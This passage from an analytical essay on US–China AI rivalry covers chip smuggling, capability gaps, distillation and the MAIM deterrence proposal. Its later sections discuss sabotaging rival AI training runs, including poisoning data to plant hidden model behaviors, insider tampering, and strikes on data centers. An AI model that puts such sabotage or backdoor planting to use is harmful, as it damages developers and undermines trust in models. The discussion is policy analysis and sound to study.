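They made the estimate in two ways. First, they listed every alleged case of chips leaving the legal supply chain, from a student with six chips to employees of an American server maker, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth. The cases added up to almost 300,000 H100e. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators and journalists find between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, most likely about a quarter, partly because authorities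 detect tax evasion at about that rate. This method produced a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

The second method started from the black market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. It multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. The assumed range for 2024 was 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Adding chips that bypass these sellers gave a median of 700,000. A computer simulation then combined the results of both methods, drawing thousands of random values for each uncertain number.

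The agreement between the two results is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence and the crucial detection rate is a guess based on other crimes. Two cases also account for about 90 percent of the computing power on the first list. One is against the server maker's employees. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company whose Malaysian data centers seemed to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Neither set of allegations had been through a trial when Epoch AI published its estimate.

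Other estimates are similar in scale. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, but that the number could be anywhere from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2024 and 2025 together was 452,000 H100e.

Nanos and colleagues find more recent signs in trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records in server exports to China, probably because Taiwan lists the first country a server is shipped to, while China lists the country where it was made. Many of these servers therefore reach China through other countries. Some are ordinary servers, but the servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, a typical price for AI servers.

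The same analysts believe that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that much power could run around a million of them. This estimate is above Epoch AI's median but well within its range, and it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Enforcement has been slow, and a government that wants good relations with its rival will sometimes hesitate to enforce its own embargo. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026, Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

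### The gap in models

China's models are much closer to America's in ability than its chip supply would suggest. According to CNAS, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, which performed about as well. In January 2026 Epoch, which combines many tests of AI ability into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the lag at "at least several months".

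These estimates differ partly because the DeepSeek figure compares two models at a good moment for China, while an average also includes slower periods. Comparing public release dates can also understate the American lead, because it misses models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners received in April 2026. Some Chinese developers now keep their best models private too, which makes their progress harder to judge.

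Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Two states might have equally good models, but the one with ten times as many chips could run far more copies for research, hacking or weapons design. The gap in usable AI is therefore wider than the lag in test scores suggests.

### Why so many chips buy so few months

Better algorithms explain much of China's success with so few chips. CNAS reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. A developer with half the leader's computing power could therefore match the leader's current model in about eight months without buying more chips, provided it learned the new methods as soon as the leader did.

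In practice the follower also gets more chips. Suppose its computing power doubles every year. Methods and chips together then double its effective computing power about every 4.8 months. If the leader has *R* times as much computing power, the follower will reach the leader's present level in about

4.8 × log₂(*R*) months.

| Leader's advantage in computing power | Months behind, with better methods only | Months behind, if chips also double yearly |
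|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 16 | 10 |
| 11 times | 28 | 17 |
| 25 times | 37 | 22 |
| 50 times | 45 | 27 |

An elevenfold advantage gives a lead of 17 months, near the middle of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in. The real gap has usually been shorter. Chinese developers may have put a larger share of their chips into training, and they have also learned from American models.

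The formula is crude, and its results depend heavily on the eight-month figure, which comes from research on earlier language models. But it shows why a chip embargo brings diminishing returns. Each doubling of the leader's advantage adds less than five months to its lead. If both sides then expand at the same rate, the follower still reaches each new level of ability, the same number of months behind. To keep extending its lead, the United States would have to increase its computing advantage every year. Huawei's expected fall from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's output would provide one such increase, if smuggling and imports did not offset it.

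Anthropic disagrees with the assumption that methods spread freely. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, so a developer with more chips should make more discoveries. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as AI models do more of the research. If American companies also kept their discoveries secret, Chinese methods would improve more slowly than the formula assumes and the lag would be longer. R1 suggests that this was not yet happening in early 2025, but AI did much less of the research then.

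### Learning from the leader's models

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from the leader's chips without owning them. The answers can include worked solutions that would otherwise take many chips and much trial and error to discover. CNAS says it is widely believed that DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how to build R1, and that it got this know-how through distillation or perhaps just informal talk at Silicon Valley parties.

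Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones because of loopholes in the controls and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. American developers can block such accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but any company that sells its models' answers to the public cannot keep all of them from competitors.

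Distillation cannot easily put the follower ahead, because the follower has to wait for the leader's stronger model. A leader could stop most distillation by keeping its best models private, but it would lose revenue that pays for more chips. It is unclear how much keeping them private would slow China, because nobody has published a good estimate of how much of Chinese models' ability comes from distillation.

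### Can China make its own?

The embargo would no longer be useful if China's chip industry could match TSMC. The main obstacle is lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted usable chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

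Memory is another bottleneck. The Chinese company CXMT has been trying to mass-produce a type of high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix began selling in 2022. In May 2026, Anthropic judged that China had made little progress in the hardest parts of the supply chain and could not make this memory at scale. It also warned that Chinese factories still benefited from loopholes in the rules on DUV machines and repairs.

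Critics argue that the controls themselves will eventually remove these obstacles. Before 2022, Chinese companies had little reason to choose a weaker and less familiar chip over Nvidia's. Now those that cannot get enough other chips buy from Huawei, and their revenue and feedback help it improve. The Chinese state is also spending heavily, including close to $100 billion through its national chip fund, and CNAS warns that this spending could create a supply chain beyond American control.

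Anthropic replies that China was trying to become self-sufficient anyway. China launched its chip fund and its Made in China 2025 plan years before the 2022 rules. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company also dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow the country's own efforts. These points weaken the critics' case but do not defeat it, because without the controls a government can still subsidize a chip factory but cannot as easily make private companies buy its chips.

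China's response to the H20 supports the critics' view. When the US let sales resume in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip even though Chinese AI companies were short of computing power. The government was apparently willing to accept slower AI progress for a while to give Chinese chipmakers a market. Selling China more American chips might therefore do less to keep it dependent on them than supporters hope.

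The ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei more customers, but the ban on lithography machines limits how many chips it can make for them. The prototype in Shenzhen suggests that this limit could ease in the early 2030s, though ASML took almost two decades to get from its first EUV prototype to high-volume production. The Chinese team could be faster because it knows that the design works and has hired people who helped to build it.

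Anthropic argues for a temporary lead, which it says would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028, and warns that the chance to secure one may not last. Anthropic would profit from tighter controls, so its claims that the controls work deserve more scrutiny than its claims about their limits. Based on the formula above, the lead it hopes for seems plausible, but only if the United States can greatly reduce smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at the same time.

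### The cost to companies and allies

American companies have lost a large market. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion after the H20 ban, mostly for chips and orders it could no longer use. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. The lost sales would have paid for some of Nvidia's research, though strong demand elsewhere has kept the company growing.

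Foreign companies bear costs from a policy they did not choose. ASML made more than a third of its machine sales in China in 2024, partly because Chinese factories were buying ahead of new restrictions. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian cloud company needs a license for chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one. If this drives Malaysian customers to American clouds, Malaysia's government will have some reason to think the rule is about more than security.

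CNAS reports that even close allies have called for AI computing that does not depend on the United States. So far they have few alternatives, because Huawei cannot meet demand in China. If China later has chips to spare, its most likely customers will be countries that resent American licenses, and the controls would then become less effective.

### What China could withhold

China has its own choke points, mainly in metals. It produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium and refines about 90 percent of its rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets that chipmaking machines, hard drives and cooling fans need. In December 2024, one day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, Beijing announced a ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

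In October 2025 China went further and copied the American method, announcing that foreign companies would need a Chinese license to trade many goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths. It planned to review case by case any sales for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and China suspended the plan. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a separate ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military remains in place.

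These controls can do damage quickly. In May 2025 a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a car factory in Chicago for about a week. But the metals are not truly rare, and other countries can build refineries within several years if their governments pay for them. Chipmakers also need only small quantities, which they can stockpile or buy at a high price. Chinese metals also get around the controls through third countries, much as American chips do. Reuters found in 2025 that American buyers were getting unusually large amounts of antimony from Thailand and Mexico.

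China has therefore had more success using its minerals to bargain with Washington than to slow American AI. The unwritten truce shows the threat of a mineral ban can restrain new chip controls, although the November rule shows the threat does not always work. An American campaign to suppress Chinese AI would have to continue despite that threat until new mines and refineries opened.

If China took the lead in AI, it could not restrict American access to chips the way the United States has restricted China's. America and its allies would still design the best chips and make the machines and memory for them, unless China had overtaken them in those areas too. A Chinese embargo on metals might delay new American data centers for a year or two, but existing chips would keep running. To cut off the supply of new chips, China would have to stop production in Taiwan by blockade or invasion, risking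 war with the United States. An autocratic leader in Beijing would therefore have to turn to sabotage or force much earlier than a leader in Washington.

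## The proposal to deter AI programs by sabotaging training runs

A state could try to slow a rival that already has many chips by sabotaging its training runs. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of such sabotage. It named the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

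No state is publicly known to have ruined another's training run. The debate over MAIM therefore relies on a few smaller incidents, estimates by security experts and arguments about how governments would behave.

### How MAIM is meant to work

A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to disarm all the others, and no promise it made beforehand could reassure them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully. The leading state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. Other states therefore have a strong motive to disable the leading project before it succeeds, and a leader that expects them to do so has less reason to pursue superintelligence.

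MAIM's supporters most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and could quickly widen a small lead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. A state would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, physical strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down before any physical strike.

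The paper also suggests ways to keep the standoff stable. Rivals should tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they might respond. They should build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that only run consumer services. Eventually they should allow inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation. This advice is unusual because following it would leave each side's most valuable technology somewhat exposed.

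Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The comparison has become less encouraging since they made it in September 2025, because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again five months later. Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can reach a verifiable agreement, which is a less demanding goal than permanent suppression.

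### Drawing a line and seeing who crosses it

A threat works best when the other side knows what will trigger it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a recursion, in which AI fully takes over AI research, makes a poor trigger because it happens gradually. A developer can approach full automation without ever taking a step that clearly justifies an attack, and by the time the automation is complete, it may be too late to respond.

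The automation of programming shows how this can happen. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports interviews with employees of leading American AI companies. Some said in early 2025 that AI already wrote as much as half of their company's code, and they expected it to write three quarters by the end of the year. No rival government publicly treated either figure as a reason for an attack.

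Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how devastating it would have to be, and no enemy has tested the threshold. Rivals could also clarify vague thresholds by talking, and a small act of sabotage would itself serve as a warning.

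These points are reasonable, but vague threats probably deter sudden, obvious acts, such as taking down a power grid, better than gradual ones. A government that automates 5 percent more of its AI research every few months can tell itself each time that it has not yet done enough to provoke sabotage.

The two sides also disagree about how much time a rival would have to sabotage a training run. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years according to most projections, which would leave enough time. If Abecassis is right, a state would have to attack well before a recursion began, when the evidence of danger was weaker.

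Monitoring a rival's AI progress may be even harder. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centers. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much, but satellites can't detect them. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised them.

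Arnold describes two ways American spies could misjudge China's AI program. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and recommend an attack. Or they might miss a new method that put China ahead. Better spying would reduce both errors but create another problem, because an agent who can watch a rival's research can usually steal it too. The rival could also feed spies false information to make its program look weaker than it is.

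Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their proposals for talks and inspections would at least reduce the confusion. The MIRI essay argues that this plan is circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but needs inspections to know when the threat is justified. The essay suggests setting the threshold for action much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see.

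An early line would suit a leader that wanted to suppress its rival, since the leader would object to all of the rival's large AI projects and would not need to judge how dangerous each one was. But the rival would have to give up nearly all advanced AI, including harmless uses, so it would have little reason to agree.

### If only the leader can sabotage

MAIM is a plan for mutual restraint. In its usual form, the lagging country threatens the leading one, and both end up moving more slowly. A leader that wanted to suppress its rivals would instead sabotage their projects while continuing its own.

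Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threatened state could switch to less dangerous methods, and that protecting the riskiest ones would use up money it needed for research. This reply assumes the leader would allow the rival some acceptable way to continue. If the leader planned to race ahead whatever the rival did, the rival would have little reason to comply, because complying would only guarantee that it stayed behind. Threats would then achieve little, and the leader would have to sabotage the rival's program repeatedly.

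Some Americans have proposed something close to this. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consulting firm Gladstone AI, say that an American superintelligence project should be heavily protected and part of a campaign to disrupt similar projects in adversary countries, with new AI abilities used to "buy America time". Delaney's review of the MAIM debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, also says that a state with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI.

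No state has such a one-sided ability today. If the United States led in AI, it would have some advantage in hardware, because Chinese developers still want American-designed chips. But Chinese suspicion of those chips limits that advantage. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its chips contained back doors. If the United States tampered with exported chips and China found out, Chinese companies would have a much stronger reason to buy from Huawei.

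If China were the leading AI power, it would have different ways to sabotage its rivals. According to Harris and Harris, most American electrical substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. China's government can also order its companies to help its spies. Arnold thinks China would find it easier to penetrate American AI companies than the United States would to penetrate Chinese ones, since an authoritarian state can watch its citizens and visitors much more closely. But many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so American spies have less need to break in to learn what those models can do.

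### What sabotage could damage

A saboteur could go after the model while it is forming or the equipment that trains it.

| Target | Possible harm | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns less, or learns a hidden behavior | Developers filter data, test the model and can retrain without suspect material |
| Software | The run crashes or produces errors | Engineers compare results with earlier versions and restore clean code |
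| Chips and servers | Machines fail or miscalculate | Operators remove faulty machines and use spares |
| Power and cooling | A whole site shuts down | Backup equipment and other sites take over some of the work |
| Staff | An insider misuses trusted access | Companies restrict access and have a second person review changes |

A saboteur can interrupt a training run more easily than ruin it. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, because chips often fail during a large run. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. It still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Sabotage that looked like an ordinary breakdown could go unnoticed among so many real ones, but Meta's engineers would still have fixed the fault and restarted from the last checkpoint.

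A subtler attack might make the model slightly worse without stopping the run. Developers monitor a model's performance throughout training and can often predict from smaller runs how well it should perform. The MIRI essay argues that they would therefore probably notice serious tampering before the run ended, and could return to the last good checkpoint even if they missed the damage at first. Damage too small to notice would not delay the rival much.

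Recovery can still be expensive. If engineers cannot tell when the tampering began, they may not know which checkpoint to trust. If they restart without finding the cause, the problem may come back. A model with a hidden behavior might also pass every ordinary test. Delaney points out that a saboteur could merely claim to have planted such a behavior. A government that could not disprove the claim might hesitate to use the model in its weapons or intelligence work, even if nobody had tampered with it.

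### Known cases

The best-documented case of sabotaged AI training involves an intern rather than foreign spies. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, dismissed him in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company accused him of altering a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) reports that a Chinese state-owned newspaper described the target as the infrastructure for training large language models.

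The size of the damage is unclear. Online rumors said that the attack had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, put the figure at $10 million in a headline. Marketing-Interactive reported that ByteDance called the rumors exaggerated and said its official projects had not suffered. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the harm, but even it said that a junior employee had interfered with a project over two months at one of China's richest technology companies. A trained agent with a foreign government's help might avoid being caught for longer, though colleagues who had read about the intern might be more watchful.

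Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes two attacks on American data centers that officials and operators mentioned to the Harris brothers. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading company's AI data center. In the other, an attack on a particular component would have shut down a similar site for months if it had succeeded. The companies, dates and attackers remain secret, so outsiders cannot check either story.

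In November 2024 the brothers also visited an AI data center with former special forces operators to look for weaknesses. One of the operators judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy an essential part of the site, which was worth about $2 billion. The data center's security chief thought repairs would take six months to a year.

Harris and Harris left the method out of the public version of their report, but they say cheap additions to the building could block the simplest forms of the attack. Replacement parts are a larger problem because manufacturers have years-long backlogs for some of them, and many come from China, which could find excuses to ship them late. This weakness would help a Chinese saboteur much more than an American one. The estimate also relies on the judgment of two people at one site. If the government made the repairs a national priority, the company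 might find substitutes faster than its security chief expected.

### Doing it again

Permanent suppression would require sabotage to keep working after the victim had learned to expect it. Stuxnet stopped being useful to its creators once researchers published how it worked. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect AI sabotage to be similarly hard to sustain. The victim can rebuild, move a training run to another data center or split it among several, and may eventually train its models at well-defended underground sites.

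Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is a long way off. Leading AI projects need huge data centers that give off a lot of heat and are hard to bury, and security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". Fixing all of this would take a company so much time and effort that it would fall behind its competitors.

Evidence from the Harris brothers supports both sides. A security expert told them that AI companies would need at least 18 months to two years to resist most operations by leading intelligence services. Resisting those services' highest-priority operations would almost certainly require entirely new data centers. A saboteur could therefore count on the victim remaining exposed for a few years. But a successful attack would persuade the victim to start improving its security at once, and a state that felt threatened could give its AI projects the protection that private companies have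 been reluctant to pay for.

Isolating a training network from the internet blocks many remote attacks, but not sabotage by employees or contractors, or through parts altered before delivery. A former intelligence official said that only control of the whole supply chain, from mining to installation, would guarantee security. No country has that control over AI hardware. These routes are slow to prepare, however. An agency may need years to place an agent on the right team, and it loses that agent if investigators trace the damage to him.

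Screening staff for spies can also harm AI research. Chinese citizens make up a large share of the researchers at leading American AI companies. Excluding them would shut out some potential spies, but the companies would also lose many loyal experts, some of whom would take their skills back to China. Close monitoring would drive away fewer people but still make research slower and less pleasant. China's AI companies recruit mostly at home, so foreign agents are harder to place there, but fear of them could lead the Chinese government to restrict travel and the exchange of ideas.

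The burden of guarding against sabotage may do more lasting damage than the sabotage itself. Delaney notes that protecting AI projects would take a lot of time and money, perhaps enough for a rival to catch up. A leader that sabotaged one Chinese run might slow several later ones, because the attack would lead to inspections, duplicated equipment and mistrust. But once China had the new defenses in place, most of this slowdown would end, and later attacks would be harder.

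Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. A government that had relied on quiet sabotage would then have to choose between accepting its rival's progress and starting an open conflict.

### AI on both sides of the attack

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, warned that AI could favor attackers, who need to find only one way in while defenders have to protect everything. It also noted that the most powerful AI tools need far more computing power than older security software, so many defenders can't run them. The computing requirement is a much smaller problem for AI companies, which own more computing power than almost anyone else.

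AI has since become very good at finding the software flaws that hackers exploit. In April 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partner organizations began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to search important software for these flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious ones in about a month. The model was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks.

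Repairs took longer. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote that he thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticized the company for withholding details. Anthropic said many of its reports were recent and volunteers could not keep up. Some had asked the company to slow down.

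The volunteers were soon much busier. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency had outages that month, which suggests that hurried repairs were also causing failures. The new flaws may also be more dangerous on average. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine.

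Publishing a security patch can also help attackers. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered an AI system that studies patches and designs attacks on computers that have not installed them. Attackers may not even need to wait for the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, using only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned.

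By the end of the year defenders seemed to be catching up in places. In September the people who maintain Linux, the operating system on most servers, were "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Two months later their leader, Linus Torvalds, suggested that the surge in AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that AI had started to produce more fixes than reports of flaws in one part of Linux.

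An AI developer can probably defend itself better than the average software user because it controls much of its own code and can fix flaws there without waiting for volunteers. Anthropic says that companies using one of its public models on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But large AI projects also use a lot of open-source software, so they inherit some flaws from projects they do not run.

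The best time for a leading state to attack would be just after it built a model much better at hacking than its rival's. It could search the rival's software for flaws while repairing its own. Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, so this advantage might last for much of a year before China had a similar model to search its own systems with. The leader would then need a newer model to find the remaining flaws. Each round would leave fewer to find, unless the rival kept introducing new ones. Flaws that an intelligence agency had saved for years would also become less useful, since someone else might use AI to find them and publish a repair at any time.

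Anthropic expects AI to make important software much safer in the long run. If it is right, hacking would become less effective at suppressing rival programs, and saboteurs would rely more on insiders and altered equipment. AI could also help with those methods, but there is less public evidence about this.

### How much delay sabotage could buy

A rough calculation suggests that steady sabotage would have to be very destructive to matter much. Suppose that a saboteur continually wastes a fraction *w* of all the rival's computing power. The rival then works as if it had only 1 − *w* of its chips. By the formula used earlier for a shortage of chips, the sabotage adds

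4.8 × log₂(1 / (1 − *w*)) months

to its lag.

| Share of computing wasted | Added lag, if chips double yearly | Added lag, with better methods only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 25% | 2 months | 3.3 months |
| 50% | 4.8 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 9.6 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 16 months | 27 months |

A campaign that destroyed half of the rival's computing would add about five to eight months to the rival's lag. Repeating it the next year would maintain that added lag without increasing it. Under the same assumptions, an elevenfold advantage in computing power would give the leader 17 months, and saboteurs would have to waste about 91 percent of the rival's computing to match that.

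The calculation could understate the effect of a well-timed attack. If saboteurs disabled the rival's only data center large enough for its most important run, the run might have to wait six months or a year for repairs. That delay could be decisive if the leader was about to gain an irreversible advantage. The attack would matter much less to a rival with several large sites.

Expert estimates vary widely and have little data behind them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware "for months or years", but they give no calculation, and blocking a supply chain is a different operation from spoiling a training run. Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI by six months or more at about 25 percent. He gets there by multiplying three guesses about Chinese threats against an American project:

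- a 70 percent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it powerless;
- a 60 percent chance that, expecting this, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months;
- a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down.

The attacks he considers range from hacking to nuclear explosions, so his figure is weak evidence of what quiet sabotage could do alone. It also concerns a follower trying to stop a leader, and a follower's project may be easier or harder to sabotage than a leader's.

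The MIRI essay describes war games its author took part in, where players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but no combination of spying, hacking or even strikes stopped AI development altogether. He acknowledges that he had seen only a few games, and their results also depend on how well the organizers thought sabotage would work.

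Actual incidents are even less informative. ByteDance says the intern's tampering did not affect its official projects, and neither of the attacks the Harris brothers heard about is known to have delayed a leading model. Companies have commercial reasons to hide such losses, and a government that had spoiled a rival's run would want the rival to keep blaming its own engineers. Sabotage may therefore have achieved more than outsiders know, but a leader planning to rely on it for decades would have no public example of it delaying a major AI program by even a few months.

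## A model of strikes on data centers and chip factories

Sabotage would probably be too slow and uncertain for a leader that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence. The leader might instead bomb the rival's data centers and chip factories, a step near the top of the MAIM escalation ladder. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026), a study by a researcher whom Delaney mentored, uses a quantitative model to estimate that such strikes would gain roughly one to five years. In the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never gained more than three years, and a serious attack would have to hit several dozen targets.

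Governments may soon want such estimates. In August, CNAS (2026) advised American policymakers to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. According to Lawfare, Beijing could also try to slow American AI if it decided a breakthrough was near.

### How the model works

The model starts with an AI system that the attacker wants to stop the defender from building, such as one better than the best human AI researchers, and estimates how much computing the defender needs to train it. The unit is effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, a country's effective compute doubles with the same chips.

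The model uses a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean for the growth of the world's total compute, and Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters and leading AI data centers for how each country's chips are spread among sites. Those data contain little about China, so the model starts from another estimate, that China has about 14 percent of the world's compute. It lowers this to 9 percent by the date of the strike, on the assumption that Washington will have closed some of the routes by which China gets American chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was already about 9 percent.

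Destroying chips also slows the discovery of better AI methods, because AI research itself uses chips. The simple formula used earlier for chip shortages leaves out this effect. The model's link between chips and better methods comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The author then removes some of the defender's chips from the forecast and measures how much this delays reaching the target. The delay depends on how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the factories, whether it keeps attacking, and whether the defender gathers its surviving chips into one project.

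### Four ways to attack

The mildest attack hits only the largest data centers, which hold between 50 and 90 percent of the defender's compute. The attacker has fairly few targets to hit because companies put most of their chips into a few huge sites. But this attack gains very little time, since the defender keeps installing new chips.

The maximum delay from an attack on the supply chain is nearly ten times as long. The world has only about ten factories that make the most advanced AI chips or join them to their memory. The author estimates that destroying these would prevent more than 90 percent of new compute for years, even if ASML and the memory makers were unharmed. Bombing only TSMC and SMIC would still create a severe shortage.

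Striking both data centers and chip factories does not raise the maximum delay much, but the attack remains useful until later in the race. A country that has lost most of its chips depends heavily on new ones, so losing its factories sets it back more.

In the harshest scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of the defender's compute and most of its chip production, then destroys 90 percent of whatever new compute comes online each month. This gains the attacker the most time, but it requires bombing another great power's territory indefinitely, which would make it much harder to negotiate an end to the war.

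### Why the losses wash out

A simple calculation shows why bombing data centers alone achieves so little. Suppose a country's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If the factories are unharmed and deliveries continue as planned, the stock after *t* years, as a multiple of what the country had before the attack, is

2.5^*t* − 0.9.

The country is back to its old total when 2.5^*t* = 1.9, which gives

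*t* = ln(1.9) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.7 years.

The country therefore takes a little over eight months to replace the nine tenths of its chips that the attack destroyed. Without the attack, it would have had 1.9 times its old stock by then, so it is still behind its original plan, but the shortfall shrinks relative to that plan. After two years, the country has 86 percent of the chips it planned to have, a total it would otherwise have reached only two months earlier.

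The table uses the same arithmetic to give a rough comparison of the four attacks. It assumes that an attack on factories cuts the country's new production to a tenth of the planned level for three years.

| Attack | Months behind plan after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% of new production | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 30 |
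| Both, then 90% of each new delivery | 40 | 49 | 54 |

These figures measure only how far the stock of chips falls behind. AI ability would fall behind by less because methods keep improving. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a program 30 months behind in chips would be about 14 months behind in ability.

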